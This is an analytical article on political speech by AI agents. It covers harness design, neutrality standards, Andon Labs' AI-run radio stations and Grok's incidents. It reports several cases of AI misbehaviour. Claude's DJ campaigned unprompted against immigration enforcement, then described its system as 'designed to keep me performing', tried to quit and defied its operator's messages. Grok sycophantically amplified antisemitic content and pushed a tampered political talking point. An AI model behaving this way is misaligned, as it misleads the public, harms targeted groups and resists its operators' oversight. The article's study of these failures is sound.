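# Political neutrality and unsupervised political speech by AI agents

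## What political speech by an AI agent is

In 2026 an AI model running its own radio station campaigned on air against US immigration enforcement, and no person reviewed its words before listeners heard them. The startup Andon Labs had given four different AI models a station each, with the same starting prompt and a $20 budget per station. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the models chose the songs, planned the programmes, managed the money and dealt with listeners without human guidance.

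Political speech includes statements about what governments, officials, parties and laws do or should do, and appeals to act on such views by voting, marching, boycotting or donating. Plain news reports also count, because the choice of stories and words can favour a side. When a campaign worker uses a chatbot to draft a leaflet, a person has chosen the message and decided to send it, so the leaflet is ordinary campaigning, done faster. When an AI agent writes and publishes a statement itself, it can be hard to tell who chose the message, or whether anyone did.

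### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. By itself, it can't look up the news or post anything. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it text, carries out the actions its output calls for, returns the results to it and keeps the process running. When the harness has a web search tool and access to a publishing account, and runs for many steps without a person directing each one, the model and harness together are an AI agent.

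Such a system involves three parties. The developer trains the model. The operator deploys it for some purpose, such as running a radio station. The user is the person who talks to it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes operators as those who build on its programming interface. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, calls operators "developers". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, "developers" direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work.

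A model's writing depends on its training and its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. The context window always includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Many agents also have a persona file, which describes the agent's character and aims. OpenClaw, a popular harness, uses several such files. According to its documentation, SOUL.md holds "persona, boundaries, tone", and other files hold the agent's name, its operating instructions and a profile of its user. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the harness puts the text of SOUL.md into the prompt before the model starts, so the agent doesn't choose whether to consult it. An operator can write the file by hand or, according to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, ask the agent to update its own persona, in which case the model writes part of its own instructions. OpenClaw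 advises people writing a persona to "have a take" and skip the filler, but warns that an agent replying in public needs a tone that suits the setting.

### One post, from search result to publication

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how these pieces fit together. It examines everything that reaches the model in a representative OpenClaw agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The example below adds a web search to an agent of that kind and follows a single post about a police shooting.

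A timer goes off (every 30 minutes to four hours on Moltbook), and the harness assembles the context window in a fixed order. In the agent that Dube and colleagues inspected, the system prompt took up about 9,600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the tool descriptions about 8,000, and the persona, memory and other configuration files about 3,430. The platform also supplied a record of the agent's activity there and a set of instructions that the harness downloads again each cycle, including one to "upvote generously".

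The harness sends all of this to the model, and the model outputs a search request, say for the day's news. The harness runs the search, pastes the results into the context window, perhaps as headlines with the first lines of each article, and calls the model again. The model may now output a request to open one of the articles, or it may already output the text of a post with a command to publish it. When it outputs a post, the harness publishes the text through the account before any person has read it. An operator who wants a check has to add one at this last step, for instance by having the harness hold each draft until a person approves it.

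When an agent on Moltbook replies to a 200-token post, that post makes up less than 0.8% of the text the model is given. Nearly all the rest is instructions, tools and persona. This is a reason not to treat an agent's post as a simple reaction to the news, although a small part of the text can still have a large influence. A fifteen-word headline about a shooting, for example, may supply the whole subject of the agent's post.

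What an agent retains afterwards depends on its harness. The Moltbook agents lose what they have browsed unless they write it to a memory file. Other set-ups keep the agent's earlier output in the context window, so Monday's broadcast is part of the input for Tuesday's.

Most of what agents publish this way has little to do with politics. In a sample of 300 Moltbook posts, Dube and colleagues counted 103 about the agent's own work, roughly 120 that were promotional or sociable, and 105 in a broad category that covers governance, policy, philosophy and psychology. A post could belong to more than one category.

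### Whether anyone asked, and whether anyone checked

Complaints about political speech by AI tend to conflate whether anyone asked the system about the subject with whether a person reviewed the statement before the public saw it. The two are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | A person reviews it first | No person reviews it first |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone asked about the subject** | A columnist asks a chatbot about a tax bill, edits the answer and prints it | A social media user tags a chatbot under a post about the bill, and its reply appears in public |
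| **Nobody asked about the subject** | A producer orders a morning monologue on any theme, the model's draft turns to the tax bill, and an editor reads it before it airs | An agent with an open microphone starts talking about the tax bill |

Unprompted speech (the bottom row) is speech on a subject that nobody asked the system to discuss. Unsupervised speech (the right-hand column) reaches the public before any person has reviewed it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produces unsupervised speech whenever it answers a user who tags it on X, but that speech is unprompted only if it strays from the question. The Andon Labs stations could bring up subjects on air without being asked, and nobody reviewed what they said before it was broadcast, so their speech could be both unprompted and unsupervised.

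Planned broadcasting with AI can be quite different. Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station* is an interview about a day when a station put cloned voices on air, with disclaimers for listeners. Staff had planned the event to start a discussion about the technology. If an editor read every script, a broadcast like that would belong in the left-hand column.

The lines between prompted and unprompted speech, and between reviewed and unreviewed speech, are not perfectly sharp. An operator who tells an agent to "cover the news" hasn't asked about a particular shooting, but could expect one to come up. The line "Have opinions", which Dube and colleagues found in the persona file of the agent they inspected, is a weaker invitation of the same kind. If someone tags a chatbot with a question about a football score and its reply moves on to border policy, the comments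 on border policy are unprompted, even though someone asked for a reply. Review also varies in degree, from an editor who checks each claim to one who skims fifty drafts in a morning. Deleting a post after complaints doesn't count as review, because the public has already seen it.

The two questions also call for different remedies. A rule against volunteering political opinions doesn't prevent a bad answer to a direct political question. An editor would catch that answer, but an editor can also approve or write slanted copy.

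### Neutral, even-handed, reticent, accurate

People who object to an AI system's politics may be applying any of four standards, and a statement can meet one while failing another. For example, an agent might post, "Police shot and killed an unarmed man last night, the fourth such death in the city this year." In this example, the man had no gun or knife and the count is right, but the police say he was driving at an officer, which a witness denies.

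The sentence is accurate. Each claim in it is true.

A report that police killed an unarmed man, followed by a running total of such deaths, isn't politically neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. "Unarmed" is literally true, but it suggests an answer to the disputed question of whether the man was a danger to anyone. The running total presents his death as part of a pattern of police violence, and the report leaves out the officer's account. Even a single figure can favour a viewpoint. In an example from the paper, someone asks a chatbot what share of a budget should go to schools, and if it answers with the current share, it may seem to endorse that share.

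Even-handedness means giving matching requests from opposing political sides equal help, depth and tone, so judging it takes at least two answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a paired-prompt test, which sends a model mirror-image requests and compares the responses. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. A model that wrote the sentence above for a civil rights group passes if it would write an equally forceful one for the police union. A model could also fail through sycophancy, the tendency to shift its answers towards what it infers its audience wants. It might tell the campaigner that the officer is a killer and the union that he is a hero.

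Reticence is declining to volunteer one's own opinion on contested political questions. The sentence about the shooting meets this standard, at least on its face, because it states no opinion. Adding "The officer should stand trial" would violate it. Anthropic's guidance for Claude compares reticence to the manners of professionals who deal with the public, and makes it a default that operators can change.

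A different sentence gives the opposite results. "Both accounts of the shooting are equally credible" sounds neutral, but if a video shows that the car was parked, the sentence is false and helps the side whose account the video contradicts. Fisher and colleagues warn about this "both-sidesism". Developers usually ask for several of the standards at once. For example, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) calls for answers on political topics to be comprehensive, accurate and balanced, but accuracy and balance can conflict when the accurate answer favors one side.

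Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, because a moderate position is still a position and inaction implicitly favours the stronger side. They propose that a model approximate neutrality by refusing to answer, giving a related answer that avoids the point, presenting every reasonable view, or labelling its own response as biased. These techniques suit a chatbot better than an agent that broadcasts. Refusing and avoiding both require a question, and nobody has asked the broadcasting agent one. The closest it can come is to leave the shooting out of the programme, but that is also an editorial choice and, by their argument, favours one side.

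### Whose speech it is

Suppose the post about the shooting causes an outcry. The developer helped shape that post by training the model and choosing its defaults. Those defaults matter most in situations the operator's instructions don't cover, where developers increasingly rely on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. An agent that is on air for hours with a short prompt will face mostly situations of this kind.

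The operator opened the account, wrote or accepted the persona file and decided whether to have an editor. If there is an editor, that person approved the words. When the agent replies to a tag, the user who tagged it chose the subject and may have baited it. Other contributors may never have heard of this agent: whoever wrote the template for its persona file, the platform that sends it new instructions every few hours, and the news outlet whose headline came up in its search.

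Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its models should behave, similarly spreads responsibility. It takes into account harms to Anthropic that occur specifically because Claude, rather than another AI or a person, performed the action. It lets operators turn off balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. It also says that someone who gets help under false pretences takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result, which would cover an operator who claimed to run a debate club and then broadcast the speeches on the radio. These are one company's rules for its own model, and they don't settle who would be liable in court.

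Listeners will probably attribute the speech to the agent itself, since that is the voice they hear. This attribution is the hardest to make sense of, because an operator can replace the model or rewrite the persona file overnight, and the same station may then broadcast different political views under the same name.

### What people disagree about

There are three competing views on how such systems should behave. One is that AI agents speaking in public should be as politically neutral as possible. Another is that an AI system should be able to criticise governments, particularly when they abuse their power, and that silence in such cases is a failure. The third is that whoever runs an agent should decide, so a campaign group could let its agent campaign and a public broadcaster could forbid its own from doing so.

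Much of the disagreement depends on three questions. The first is whether the political content comes from the model or from its set-up, meaning the prompt, the persona, the search results and the agent's own earlier words. If it comes mostly from the model, leaving the choice to operators gives them less control than it seems to. The second is whether anyone can measure neutrality. A duty to be neutral means little if nobody can tell who has broken it, and Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. The third is what kind of supervision works for an agent that may publish at any hour, since having a person approve every sentence would remove much of the reason for running an agent.

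## The AI radio station that campaigned against US immigration enforcement

Claude's station took up the issue of immigration enforcement in January 2026, about a month after Andon Labs launched the project, and was still directing listeners to campaign groups in March. The other three stations had the same starting prompt and could search the same news, but Andon says none of them took up a comparable cause. Andon didn't design the experiment to test the four models' politics.

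### The set-up

RAIN News' *Four AI radio stations demonstrate potential and peril* describes Andon Labs as a San Francisco research company that evaluates AI safety and capability. Before the radio stations, the company had put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson wrote in the Hacker News discussion *We let AIs run radio stations* that Andon wants to find out whether and when AIs can run companies. He thinks an AI would have to be able to acquire resources by itself before it could take over from humans. The vending machines are meant to measure that ability in retail, and the radio stations in media. Politics wasn't part of the plan, so Andon probably chose its measures of political talk after hearing the broadcasts.

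The stations started in December 2025. According to Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), each agent received $20, enough to buy a few songs. Besides choosing music and planning programmes, the agents could read and answer posts on X, check their listening figures and search the web for news and other topics to discuss on air. Each agent's starting prompt included the instruction "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit" and, after a passage that Andon left out of its post, the sentence "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." Neither mentions politics or news.

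For the first months, the software ran a simple loop in which the agent picked a song, queued it, wrote some commentary, checked X and started again. The model had to find something new to say many times a day, around the clock, with very little outside input. Almost nobody was listening before the public launch in May, and Andon added a phone line only around then, according to Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with ChatGPT's help that summarises a follow-up Andon published in July. For most of the winter, then, the agents' main contact with the world was through their own searches.

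Andon describes the stations as running without humans. This is true of what went out on air, but the company's staff chose the models, replaced them and eventually rebuilt the software.

| Station | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies (Claude) | Claude Haiku 4.5 during the winter; Claude Opus 4.7 since April |
| Backlink Broadcast (Gemini) | Gemini 3 Pro, 10–17 December; Gemini 3 Flash, 17 December–28 April; Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30 April |
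| OpenAIR (GPT) | GPT-5.5 by 13 May |
| Grok and Roll Radio (Grok) | Grok 4.3 since May |

Much of the press coverage names the wrong model. The political turn happened under Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Opus 4.7 is a much larger model that arrived months later. The mistake is easy to make because Andon's post introduces each station by the model that was running it on the day of publication, 13 May. The Decoder names the right Claude model but makes the same kind of error about Gemini. It credits Gemini 3.1 Pro with the station's charming first days, when Gemini 3 Pro was running it.

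### From Venezuela to Minneapolis

Claude's station was already covering political news before the story that made it notorious. On 5 January its subject was Venezuela.

Two days later, an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, as she tried to drive away in Minneapolis. Fortune's *ICE shooter in Minneapolis identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026), an Associated Press report from 9 January, named the officer and said that, according to court records, a fleeing car had once dragged him 100 yards. That detail helps explain why the officer might fear a moving car, though someone who thinks the killing was indefensible may see it as an excuse.

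Claude's agent found the story through a web search on 8 January. It named Good on air and condemned the White House. A listener to the archived clips copied one broadcast into the Hacker News thread. The broadcast aired at 12:16 pm on a Thursday, probably within hours of the search, since 8 January was a Thursday. The script described tear gas in the streets and federal agents clashing with protesters "demanding accountability". It then introduced Katy Perry's "Roar", a pop hit about self-confidence, as a song "about refusing to be silent".

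That script isn't neutral, even if every detail in it is accurate, because it contains the protesters' demand and nothing from the other side, and it invites the listener to hear the song as a call to join in. The DJ role contributed to this slant, since a DJ has to link the talk to the next track, and almost any song about courage or freedom can be linked to a protest.

More songs of this kind followed. O'Brien's report for The Verge, *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can’t be trusted alone*, lists Marvin Gaye's "What's Going On", Bob Marley's "Get Up, Stand Up" and Pete Seeger's "Solidarity Forever". According to The Decoder, the agent spent the rest of its budget on protest music, though the whole budget had started at only $20. The purchases may still have had a lasting effect. The stations owned few songs and repeated them often, so an agent that had bought protest songs would have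 to keep introducing them.

Later in the month the station went from commenting on an event to addressing ICE agents directly. Accounts differ on the date, and O'Brien gives 23 January. The station had so few listeners that it's unlikely any ICE agent heard it.

Andon reports that the activism continued after the story of the shooting had left the context window. The model no longer had the articles it had found, but it presumably still had its recent commentary, its schedule and its music library, all of which the story had already shaped. On 4 March, eight weeks after the killing, a long broadcast directed listeners to real immigration justice organisations. This is the clearest case of campaigning in the published record, because it asked the audience to do something.

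By March the station's broadcasts also dwelt on unions, strikes and work-life balance, and then on the DJ's own working conditions. On 4 March the DJ described the system as "designed to keep me performing". Andon says the DJ objected to working 24 hours a day and tried to quit. The company responded with automated messages of encouragement, but the DJ treated them as orders from an authority and its replies became defiant.

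It's hard to say how far this broke the rules Anthropic sets for its models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes political reticence the default. Nothing in the published part of Andon's prompt lifts that default, although a model could take the request for a "radio personality" as permission to have opinions. Anthropic also published the constitution in 2026, after Haiku 4.5 had gone on air.

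### What the word counts measure

In Andon's word counts from Claude's station, daily uses of "accountability" rose from 21 to 6,383 and those of "federal" from 13 to 11,031, while those of "eternal" fell from 3,182 to 27.

These can't be counts of words spoken on air. Saying "federal" 11,031 times in a day would mean saying it about every eight seconds. A presenter who talked nonstop at 150 words a minute would say 216,000 words in a day, and "federal" would make up 5% of them, which is roughly how often English speakers use "the". "Federal" and "accountability" together would make up 8%. The station also played music, so their real share of its speech would have to be even higher.

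The total must include something other than speech. Andon may have counted everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, tool commands and drafts that never aired. When Grok 4.3 took over Grok's station, for example, only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained any spoken text. Andon may also have counted the text sent to the model, in which case the same words would be counted again at every step. If the context window contained "federal" 50 times and the software called the model 220 times in a day, the total would reach 11,000 even if the model wrote nothing new. News articles about ICE use the word often, so such a count would partly measure what the agent had been reading.

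By contrast, the figures for Gemini's station look like counts of actual speech. Its catchphrase, "Stay in the manifest", reached 229 uses a day, or about one every six minutes, which is roughly how often a DJ would say it if they used it in every break between songs.

So the counts are good evidence that the vocabulary around Claude's agent changed completely, but they don't reliably measure how political the station sounded. A better measure would be the share of spoken segments that mention immigration enforcement, with a separate figure for those that take a side.

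The fall in "eternal" may be the most informative of the three numbers. The Decoder mentions that the station also went through a spiritual phase, and the agent's use of the word 3,182 times a day suggests that it was already stuck on a theme before it turned to Minneapolis. If so, the January news replaced one fixation with another, and the agent's repetitiveness needs a separate explanation from its politics.

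### The other three stations

GPT's station was the least political. It mentioned real political entities 1.3 times a day on average, or about 200 times over five months, and never more than 11 times in one day. Each of the other three stations passed 100 mentions on several days. GPT's broadcasts sounded more like short stories than radio, with remarks on producers and release years. O'Brien quotes one line about a postcard to a stairwell window.

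OpenAIR never made more than 11 political mentions in a day, so it can't have covered the killing of Renee Good in any depth. Even a short bulletin would name ICE, the White House and a few officials, and it would air more than once. Andon treats the station as the model of how AI radio sounds when nothing goes wrong. That seems fair for a music station, but if people relied on it for news, leaving out the week's biggest political story would be a serious failure. Fisher and colleagues would add that silence also favours one side.

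Gemini's station began repeating corporate jargon in the same week that Claude's fell into a political rut. The two agents used different models but the same software, and both had been running for about four weeks. Gemini's phrase "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January, the day after Claude's broadcasts on Venezuela. The station was using it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January. By February its commentary rotated through eight show names, one for each part of the day, with the same paragraph structure every time.

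Gemini's earlier phase resembles Claude's even more closely. Within 96 hours of launch, the agent was working through historical disasters and pairing each with a song. It followed the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, with Pitbull and Ke$ha's "Timber". The model's logged reasoning, which Andon published, shows that the match was deliberate. It gives the theme as falling trees and includes the line "it's literally 'it's going down.'" Claude's agent used the same method with "Roar", taking the mood from a real event and the link from the song title. But that event was a death that week rather than deaths in 1970, and the agent sounded like an activist where Gemini's had sounded callous.

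Gemini's station did produce one political story of its own. When its purchases failed because it could no longer pay for music, it told listeners that it faced "an absolute digital blockade" by "corporate algorithms". O'Brien compares the result to the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. Gemini's agent treated a declined payment as censorship, much as Claude's agent had treated messages of encouragement as a conflict with authority. Both agents knew very little about their own circumstances but described them as a struggle against someone powerful.

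Grok's station malfunctioned too much to compare with the others. It gave the same weather report, 56 degrees and clear skies, about every three minutes for 84 days. It mixed its reasoning into its speech, and once broadcast a segment that consisted of the word "post". It still passed 100 political mentions on several days, as did Gemini's station, which shows the limits of Andon's count. The count picks up names without distinguishing a joke from a news item or a denunciation, and it doesn't adjust for how much each station talked.

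### One run of each model

Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* stresses that the DJs developed wildly different personalities from the same instructions. Andon ran each station only once, so the differences may be due to chance rather than to the models, though many readers will attribute them to the models. A user called jablongo raised this problem in the thread lukaspetersson started, pointing out that a single run may wander from theme to theme and end up somewhere by chance. Another user asked whether two separate Claudes would develop similar personalities, which would be worth testing.

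Haiku 4.5 turned political in its only run, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate in this set-up of anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. GPT's single non-political run is compatible with a rate from 0% to 97.5%. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the two runs are weak evidence of a difference between the models. If all four models were equally prone to political fixation and one station developed it, there would be a one in four chance that it was Claude's.

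It wouldn't take a huge study to do better. With ten runs of each model, if eight of the ten Claude stations and one of the ten GPT stations were political, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. Running those twenty stations for five weeks would produce 100 weeks of broadcasting, compared with about 87 from Andon's four stations in their first five months.

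If a station can turn political on any day, GPT's station went about 150 days without doing so, while Claude's turned political after about a month. That is some evidence of a real difference, and more than the number of runs alone suggests. But the days aren't independent, because an agent's earlier output shapes what it writes next. A station that has settled into either quiet talk about record producers or protest is likely to continue that way.

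The model changes don't provide a clean comparison either. The Decoder describes Claude's station as apparently more stable since Opus 4.7 took over in April. But during the spring, Andon also moved all four stations to the more capable software that runs its shop and café, which lets the agents send emails and work on longer tasks. The stations also gained a public audience in May, and the news had changed. Any of these could have calmed the station, and nobody ran Haiku 4.5 on the new software or Opus 4.7 on the old.

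Almost all of the evidence comes from Andon, which picked the excerpts and did the counting. The recordings and logged reasoning are real evidence that these broadcasts happened, and anyone can now listen to the stations, so one Hacker News commenter went too far in dismissing the results as meaningless without the source code. But Andon's post presents the best clips, and the winter broadcasts had almost no audience, so few independent witnesses can say what a typical hour of Thinking Frequencies sounded like in January.

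Andon also benefits from striking results. O'Brien calls the project a stunt and says that almost everything the company does "feels like a satirical art project". Petersson accepts that the experiments attract publicity, but says their purpose is to give the public more evidence of what AIs do when let loose in the world. He also says he favours a pause on large AI training runs. This suggests that a dull station would have got less space in the post than a rebellious one, though not that Andon made anything up. The press did pay less attention to GPT's station.

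### Whether the choice of cause was arbitrary

Andon thinks Claude's fixation on this event was "probably arbitrary", and that with different news the agent would have radicalised in the same way around something else.

This combines two claims, and the evidence for them is quite different. The first, that the agent could have fixed on another event, seems likely. It had focused on Venezuela three days earlier, had apparently been through a spiritual phase, and later became absorbed in labour rights. The killing of Renee Good stood out to the agent only because it was shocking and widely reported on a day when the agent ran a search.

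A reader could also easily take "arbitrary" to mean that the agent could have ended up on either political side, though Andon doesn't say so explicitly. The record is weak evidence against this. Opposition to immigration enforcement, support for unions and strikes, and "Solidarity Forever" are all associated with the American left. An agent with no leaning might have chosen a different story that week, or told the same story from the officer's side. But these themes aren't independent, so one early choice could account for everything that followed. Protest songs in the United States come largely from the labour and civil rights movements, so once the music library is full of them, unions are an obvious next subject.

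The news alone doesn't explain the activism, because GPT's agent could search the same news and didn't become an activist. The experiment also doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 would do this with any news. To find out, someone would have to run the same model several times with different stories as the first big event, including some that anger conservatives, such as a killing by a man the authorities had failed to deport, or officials closing a church. If the agent campaigned against the government each time, it would have a habit of opposing authority. If it campaigned only over the stories that anger the left, it would have a partisan lean. If it took up the conservative causes just as readily, Andon's word "arbitrary" would be right in the stronger sense too.

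These possibilities call for different responses from a developer, and Anthropic is best placed to investigate them. It doesn't seem to have commented publicly, and neither The Decoder's article nor O'Brien's includes a statement from it.

### After the public launch

The stations opened to the public on 14 May, and thousands of people tuned in. Shimabukuro reports that, as of Andon's 7 July update, Claude's station was the most popular.

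| Station | Listening hours since launch | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

The politically quietest station drew well under half of Claude's audience. Andon attributes Claude's lead to warmth, because the agent often acknowledged listeners individually and GPT engaged with them less. Many people had also just read that Claude's DJ was a revolutionary, and presumably tuned in to hear it. The gap therefore isn't good evidence that listeners reward activism. Still, the agents had instructions to turn a profit and could see their listening figures, which would have given them no reason to say less about politics.

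The station still aired political content after Haiku 4.5 stopped running it. Around the launch, when Opus 4.7 was in charge, a listener wrote on Hacker News that Claude was "getting very easily steered into political directions" and was playing a lot of union protest music with commentary. The listener learned about the history of "Which Side Are You On?", a union song from 1931. This is one person's impression, but it describes a different problem from January's. The agent took up its cause in the winter with almost nobody listening, so it can't have been trying to please an audience. By the launch it had an audience, and some listeners were trying to see what they could get the DJs to say.

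Listeners had considerable influence over the agents running the other stations. Grok's agent accepted one dollar, treated the payer as a major sponsor and mentioned the payer's name 131 times. Listeners persuaded Gemini's agent to switch languages, and it once broadcast a Nazi marching song, then apologised. Grok's output later deteriorated so badly that Andon paused the station.

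## Other AI systems that took political positions in public

Elon Musk's company xAI traced the antisemitic posts that its chatbot Grok published in July 2025 to three lines of old instructions. Nobody has found a cause this definite for the activism of Claude's radio station. Other AI companies have mostly explained less than xAI did that month. In one case, the only detailed explanation came from the chatbot itself, which had no way to determine the cause.

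### Two Chinese chatbots in 2017

In the summer of 2017, a user of the Chinese messaging service QQ asked a chatbot called BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party, and it answered "no". *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (Li and Jourdan, 2017) also reports that when a user declared "Long live the Communist Party!", BabyQ asked whether such a corrupt and useless system could live long. XiaoBing, a Microsoft chatbot on the same service, told users that its dream was to go to America. The BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* adds that when a user asked BabyQ if democracy was good, it replied that there needed to be democracy.

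All of these were replies to individual users' prompts. They became public only when users posted screenshots, some of which Reuters couldn't verify.

The companies gave no cause. Tencent, which runs QQ, said that independent firms provided the bots and that both were offline for "adjustments". A representative of Turing Robot, the Beijing firm behind BabyQ, told This Week in Asia for its article *My China Dream is moving to the United States* that the firm censored conversations containing any of more than 100,000 sensitive words. He said it had done this since launching its chatbots, without the government telling it to. The Communist Party must be an obvious entry on such a list. So if the screenshots are genuine, either the QQ version ran without the filter or users found wording that got past it.

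A filtering failure can explain why a chatbot's answer reached the public, but not where the answer came from. One Beijing developer told This Week in Asia that chatbots learn from the internet, so whatever they say "reflects what we truly think". That probably overstates it, because the internet is also full of jokes and provocation, and the BBC notes that mischievous users had targeted the bots.

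Tencent withdrew both bots, and it's unclear whether the government ordered this. When Li and Jourdan tested BabyQ on its developer's website that week, it suggested changing the topic. XiaoBing, still running on another Tencent service, answered questions about Chinese politics by saying it was "too young to understand". Fisher and colleagues list avoiding answers like these as one way to approximate neutrality. But when someone asked XiaoBing for China's population, it declared its love for the nation. The adjusted bots would no longer criticise the government but could still praise the country, so they were hardly neutral.

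### How Grok comes to speak in public

Grok's record is more useful for finding causes because xAI promised in May 2025 to publish its system prompts and later explained its worst failure in detail. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a paper about sexualised images, cites an analysis of 41,000 of Grok's public exchanges with X users. The users mostly wanted information, fact-checks or a contribution to a debate, so most of what Grok writes about politics is probably in reply to a user.

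xAI also owns X. One company trains the model, writes its standing instructions and runs the platform that publishes its replies, so there is no separate operator to share the blame or to contradict the company's account.

A single sentence in Grok's instructions can change what it tells the public about powerful people. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and then asked to see its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the chatbot disclosed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said Musk wasn't involved. xAI's own checks hadn't caught the change, and the company reversed it after users pointed it out.

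### "White genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast's account asked Grok about Orioles player Gunnar Henderson's statistics and got a reply about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok also brought up the subject in reply to questions about animals and taxes. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours.

The phrase refers to the claim that someone is organising the killing of white South Africans, especially farmers. Musk has promoted the claim, but there is no evidence for it. One reply that Czopek quotes called it "highly debated", gave the case for it, and then noted that South African courts had called it "imagined". In that reply, at least, the altered prompt affected the subject more than the conclusion. The reply still misled readers by presenting an unsupported claim as an open question, which is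 the both-sidesism that Fisher and colleagues warn about.

xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement neither quotes the instruction nor identifies who wrote it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its existing review process. Grok had already given a user much the same explanation, answering that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, as SpaceDaily reports.

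To people on X who had asked about baseball, this speech looked unprompted, but someone with access to the system prompt had asked for it. Anyone who saw only the replies could easily have concluded that the model had developed an obsession, as Claude's DJ seemed to.

xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its review of changes and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These measures deal with secret changes to the prompt. They don't help if the company approves an instruction that turns out badly, or if an old instruction comes back by accident. In the same month, Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder reported at the time that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible.

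### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Early news reports blamed a different instruction from the ones that xAI later identified.

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. On 6 July, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt, including to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated.

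When the New York Times asked again about political violence, Grok now associated the left with more incidents. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's tests, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the original answer about violence was correct, so the update also made Grok less accurate on that question.

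Not all of Grok's posts from those days favoured the right. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* quotes one in which Grok said that Trump's cuts to the weather agency, pushed by Musk's own cost-cutting team, had contributed to deaths in the Texas floods, and added "Facts over feelings".

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok's posts became far more extreme. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video game character, and linked Jewish surnames to left-wing activism. Users prompted some of this. One asked which historical figure would best "deal with this problem", and neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into going further. But in another thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, apparently wrongly, and then drew attention to the account's surname without being asked.

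NPR, writing the next day, attributed the behaviour to the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI had removed that Tuesday. xAI's own explanation, published on 12 July, was that a software update had added a block of outdated instructions to what Grok received. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* dates the update to about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and reports that it was live for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the problem goes away. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it blamed:

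- The first told Grok to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response".
- The third told it to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

The second and third lines explain how the replies could become so extreme. Under a neo-Nazi's post, matching the tone and being engaging meant writing similar content, and each reply became part of the thread that Grok would match next. xAI acknowledged that the lines had made Grok reinforce users' leanings, including hate speech earlier in the thread. This is sycophancy, and Musk similarly called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". The outdated block also told Grok to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality, so an instruction to be neutral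 evidently doesn't achieve much when other instructions conflict with it.

xAI's explanation fits the timing better than the early one does. The "politically incorrect" line had been in the prompt for about two days before the worst posts, while the outdated block arrived the night before them. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also reports that the prompt for Grok 4, the model that xAI released on 9 July, contained the same permission to be politically incorrect. The company would hardly have kept that line if its tests had implicated it. On the other hand, the finding rests on xAI's own tests, and blaming stale code was less embarrassing than blaming a deliberate editorial choice. The line that xAI kept is also close in meaning to the first one it blamed. The main difference is that the line it kept asks for evidence.

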